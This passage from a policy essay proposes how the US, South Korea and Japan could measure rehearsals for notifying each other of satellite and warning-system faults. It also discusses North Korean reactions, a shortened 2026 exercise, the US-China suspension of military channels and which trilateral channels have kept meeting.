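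Ariga suggests using existing exercises as "governance laboratories", where people rehearse how to communicate and avoid interfering with each other under stress. This is sensible because the exercises already bring the right militaries together, but Ariga does not explain how to judge whether a rehearsal went well.

### What a rehearsal should measure

A small team of controllers could make a simulated satellite feed unreliable at a recorded time, without warning the participants. Satellite operators, network defenders and missile-warning officers from all three countries would then have to work out what was happening. Freedom Edge already has a joint control group that could run this exercise.

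The controllers should first measure how long officials in one domain take to inform those in another. The clock should start when the ten-minute outage rule requires a notice and stop when an officer in the other domain correctly reads back what to do. The procedure allows two minutes to send the notice and two to read it back, so the pass mark is four minutes. Controllers should record the slowest time as well as the median. If nine notices take two minutes and the tenth takes 40, the median is still two minutes, but a commander could have acted before the tenth arrived.

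US forces already collect similar data. DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes a test squadron that studied a whole exercise with British participation, including how long the force took to complete an attack and how well its data links worked. Halldale's *Pacific Forces Rehearse Joint Combat Through Simulation* reports that teams in a Pacific missile-defence simulation, which included Japanese F-35 simulators, could use a tool called SPEAR to replay two hours of sensor tracks and command data in 30 minutes. Such a recording could show when a notice reached a screen but not whether anyone understood it, so the read-back is still necessary.

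The crossing time may fall anyway. *At last, Army seeing progress in Pacific network* (Williams, 2026) reported that recent exercises brought the US Army and its foreign partners closer to seeing their data on a single screen. That would help with faults only if fault notices appeared on the same screen.

Controllers should also measure the share of alerts that participants attribute to the right cause. If 12 of 20 test alerts come from software faults, a headquarters that always blames software will score 60% without looking at any evidence. Controllers should therefore use equal numbers of alerts from each cause, such as software faults, solar storms, jamming, intrusions and simulated missiles. With five causes, guessing would score about 20%. The simulated missiles are essential because officers would otherwise learn that every alert in an exercise is false.

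Exercise controllers could score attribution after ten minutes and again after two hours. They should accept "unknown" as an answer and penalize a wrong answer more than an honest "unknown". A low score at ten minutes is fine if most answers were "unknown", but several confident accusations of jamming would be a bad sign.

The simplest measure is whether anyone used the channel. Controllers should not remind participants that it exists. If an officer telephones a friend in the other command instead, the information may arrive just as quickly, but controllers should record this separately because the friend will eventually move to another post. The American risk-reduction centre handled only 26 cyber messages in six years, which shows how little governments may use a working channel.

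One exercise a year provides too little evidence of how reliably officers use the channel. Suppose controllers run ten tests over five days and officers use the channel in nine. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. If they use it in 45 of 50 tests, the range narrows to roughly 78% to 97%. Duty officers could get 50 results a year by sending one unannounced test message a week. At four minutes per test, this would take each pair of offices less than four hours a year.

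The yearly exercise could then concentrate on what weekly tests can't reproduce, such as several failures at once. At a 2026 air exercise in Alaska, a multinational intelligence team had to produce urgent assessments and practise finding other routes for its information while controllers simulated communications failures, according to DVIDS's *Integrated intelligence cell sharpens readiness during RED FLAG-Alaska 26-2*. The allies should also practise rerouting missile warnings in case the connection through Hawaii fails. Part of the technical testing could take place in Pacific Dragon, a separate missile-defence and data-link exercise that the US Navy runs every two years. The most recent one was in August 2026, according to Seapower's *U.S., allies, partners executed Pacific Dragon 2026 exercise*.

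A rehearsal can cause a false alarm, as a training scenario did at NORAD in 1979. Simulated tracks should stay on a separate network. Every practice message should carry the word "EXERCISE" in a form that software cannot remove, and any participant should be able to stop the rehearsal if a real missile appears.

The allies could also rehearse a little with their opponents. American and Chinese officers could agree on a monthly test message and record only whether the other side acknowledged it. The UN Command was still testing the Panmunjom hotline with the North Korean army twice a day in 2023, so even very hostile militaries can keep up such a routine.

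### How North Korea reads the exercises

North Korea regards Freedom Edge as preparation for an attack. On the first day of the 2026 round, its defence minister, Kim Song Gi, said that three-way military cooperation was becoming "a dangerous offensive entity accompanied by nuclear elements" and threatened "more powerful and resolute action" (Korea JoongAng Daily, *North Korean defense minister slams trilateral military exercise*, 2026). A year earlier, another senior North Korean official called the exercise the "most offensive war drill for aggression" (The Korea Times, *US preparing for Freedom Edge joint exercise with S. Korea, Japan*, 2026).

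Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *DPRK defense chief vows strong countermeasures against U.S. confrontational moves* (2026) quoted the phrase about an offensive entity but left out the nuclear elements.

The allies describe the exercise as defensive, but they also want Pyongyang to notice it. A South Korean admiral said it would "send a message" to a destroyer North Korea had commissioned the day before. The 2025 round included practice in attacking and boarding ships, as well as missile defence. A North Korean planner could reasonably conclude that these skills would be useful in a blockade.

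Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of North Korea's reaction is fear and how much is propaganda. Cutting back exercises has not stopped its complaints. On 31 August, ten days after Washington and Seoul ended their own summer exercise early, North Korea denounced the coming Freedom Edge round as "air espionage", according to Anadolu Agency's *North Korea denounces upcoming US-South Korea-Japan military drills as 'air espionage'*.

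Even a rehearsal that takes place mostly indoors can alarm an opponent. In November 1983 NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in a command-post exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some of its nuclear-capable aircraft on higher alert. Historians still disagree about how dangerous this was. Northeast Asian officers also have more exercises to interpret than they used to. Parameswaran (2026) notes in *Military Exercises and Security Multialignment in Asia Amid US-China Competition* that military exercises are multiplying across Asia as the United States and China compete.

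A fault rehearsal can avoid most of this risk because no ship or aircraft has to move. The allies could publish its dates and purpose, and the UN Command could announce it over the Panmunjom line, as it has done for larger exercises. Participants should simulate any rise in readiness on paper.

### How a president halved an exercise in five days

Ulchi Freedom Shield is the main summer exercise of the United States and South Korea. On 16 August 2026, the day before it began, Donald Trump wrote that it was too late to cancel the exercise but that the Pentagon should "substantially reduce" it. Trump called the exercise "inappropriate and hostile" towards North Korea and cited a "very good relationship" with Kim Jong Un, according to The Pulse of NH's *US-South Korea military drills to end early after Trump order, Seoul says*. He also complained that South Korea had refused to join the war against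 Iran.

By Wednesday the two militaries had agreed to cut the exercise from 11 days to five, according to AsiaOne's *US, South Korea to cut length, scope of military drills* (2026). The exercise ended that Friday. The Pentagon cancelled some live training and turned other parts into simulations, and one of its officials said American training objectives had not suffered.

Ulchi Freedom Shield is largely a computer-simulated command-post exercise, according to Business Standard's *South Korean, US militaries shorten drills after Trump ordered reduction*. Its staff practise making decisions, whereas Freedom Edge mainly trains ships and aircraft to work together. President Trump therefore shortened the exercise better suited to practising how to respond to a bad warning.

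Freedom Edge went ahead two weeks later as scheduled, and Jost said its scope, scale and training objectives had not changed. It may have been spared because Trump's complaint was about exercises with South Korea alone, and cancelling Freedom Edge would have affected Japan as well. Some analysts thought the contrast showed Washington turning its attention from North Korea to China, according to Hwang (2026), in *[Key Points] Freedom Edge drills highlight shifting US regional priorities*. Or Freedom Edge may have attracted less attention. One year is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and a president who can halve an exercise already under way could also cancel Freedom Edge.

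### How China cut its military channels, and how they came back

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. On 5 August, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that China was cancelling three sets of military talks. The announcement did not mention the emergency telephone line, though Chinese officers reportedly left American calls unanswered that week. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, a summary of a South China Morning Post report, describes Beijing's response less specifically, as suspending a hotline.

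| Channel cancelled in August 2022 | First contact after the break | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Defence policy talks | January 2024, in Washington | 17 months |
| Maritime safety talks | April 2024, in Hawaii | 20 months |
| Talks between regional commanders | September 2024, by video | 25 months |

During the gap, on 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina. That same day the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing refused.

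The presidents agreed in November 2023 to reopen the channels, but contact remained limited. The two defence ministers agreed on military communication channels again in Malaysia in autumn 2025. The regional commanders held talks in person in August 2026 for the first time in two years. The crisis-communication working group met that November, led by a Pentagon director and a Chinese senior colonel.

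This history counts against Ariga's argument that the most durable safeguards operate "below the level of summit diplomacy". Two of the three cancelled channels were working-level meetings, and they resumed only after the presidents had met. But Ariga makes the argument mainly about the three allies, whose officials want to keep talking even when their leaders lose interest. Between rivals, cutting off contact is an easy way to protest, and officials who keep talking against orders could lose their jobs.

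A government negotiating an arrangement with China should therefore assume that Beijing will suspend it at some point. The maritime agreement of 1998 stayed in force throughout the break, so officers had nothing to renegotiate when they met again. A new agreement should have no expiry date, so that officers can again resume without renegotiating. The two governments could also exempt test messages and questions about interference from any suspension. China might ignore this exemption in a serious dispute, but a duty officer could keep acknowledging messages without a meeting.

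### Which protections work among the allies

Kanodia interviewed more than 40 officials, scholars and policymakers about what would happen to three-way cooperation after all three Camp David leaders had left office. Kanodia considers it unlikely that a leader will wreck the arrangement, but also unlikely that it will keep its earlier momentum. In Kanodia's view, the most likely outcome is that officials carry on without much support from their leaders.

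The paper's list of meetings partly supports this. It gives dates for 19 three-way dialogues and exercises, seven of them held in 2025 before the paper appeared that December.

| Type of channel | Number listed | Met in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders, ministers and national security advisers | 6 | 1 |
| Below ministers, run by defence ministries or armed forces | 4 | 4 |
| Below ministers, run by other officials | 9 | 2 |

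Channels below ministerial level did better overall than ministerial ones, but the difference between military and civilian channels is larger. The space-security dialogue had met only once, in November 2023. The cyber working group also did not meet in 2025, but it resumed in 2026. The sample is small and some of the dialogues never had a fixed schedule, but the record suggests that a fault-notice procedure would be safer as part of the military warning link than as the subject of a new diplomatic dialogue.

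Money is a more basic problem. The three governments tried to set up a crisis line between their foreign ministers or national security agencies, but gave up because of inadequate funding and bureaucratic delays, according to an interview that Kanodia cites. Their officials met at least 80 times over roughly the same period. Their defence ministries do have a line, but Kanodia doubts that it is enough to coordinate a joint response.

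The paper's recommendations include reviving that crisis line, continuing the tabletop exercises, giving each working group clear goals and defining what the Seoul secretariat is for. They also include making the missile-warning link more accurate and widening its coverage. These aims are reasonable, but a duty officer's procedure needs only some of them. The crisis line would help once a fault started to affect leaders' decisions. The secretariat could keep the current text of the procedure and the contact list, which needs updating whenever an officer changes jobs.

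Kanodia's most useful proposal is to post liaison officers at the allied commands in Seoul and Tokyo, and to seat those already in Hawaii near each other. Liaison officers can ask in person what an odd message means. Moving desks in Hawaii would be easier, since posting a uniformed Japanese officer to a headquarters in South Korea would probably revive the arguments of 2012.

Written procedures also protect against routine staff turnover. If officers stay in a post for about two years, each will take part in Freedom Edge twice at most, while the weekly test would give them about 100 chances to practise. Without either, the procedure would depend on officers knowing what was agreed at a meeting their predecessors attended.

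The fault notices should also share the warning link's budget. An official who had never heard of a separate programme could easily cut it, but nobody is likely to cut the link while North Korea keeps firing missiles. None of these measures would stop a president determined to end the arrangement. Kanodia also worries that officials cannot sustain the partnership indefinitely without guidance from their leaders, especially while the Trump administration is shrinking the American bureaucracy.

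### Is it safer to be quiet?

Jung Jae Kwon, writing for the University of California's IGCC, observes that Freedom Edge took place in 2026 without much publicity, "perhaps deliberately so". Low publicity can help. A president looking for something to offer Kim Jong Un will think of the exercises that Kim's government complains about most, and it is unlikely to complain much about a message format for broken satellites. South Korean politicians also have less reason to attack cooperation with Japan when it gets little public attention.

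But obscurity also makes a channel easy to neglect. The crisis line failed and the space dialogue lapsed without any public dispute. When Kanodia's paper appeared, no leader had denounced three-way cooperation, yet 12 of the 19 listed channels had not met that year. Neglect seems to have been the more common danger, at least among the allies.

Secrecy would be worse than either, as the South Korean government found with the 2012 intelligence agreement. There is also less reason for it now. In a 2025 poll that Kanodia cites, 54% of South Koreans said relations with Japan were good, up from 42% the year before.

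The allies could publish the procedure and the number of tests each year, and avoid ceremonies and press conferences. The test scores should go to the three legislatures' defence committees in closed session, because an opponent could exploit details such as one notice in ten taking 40 minutes. Seeing the scores would give a few lawmakers in each country a reason to ask questions if the tests stopped. The commanders who rely on the warning picture would defend the procedure more strongly than the lawmakers, since they would notice the loss first and could argue that their troops' safety justified the money.
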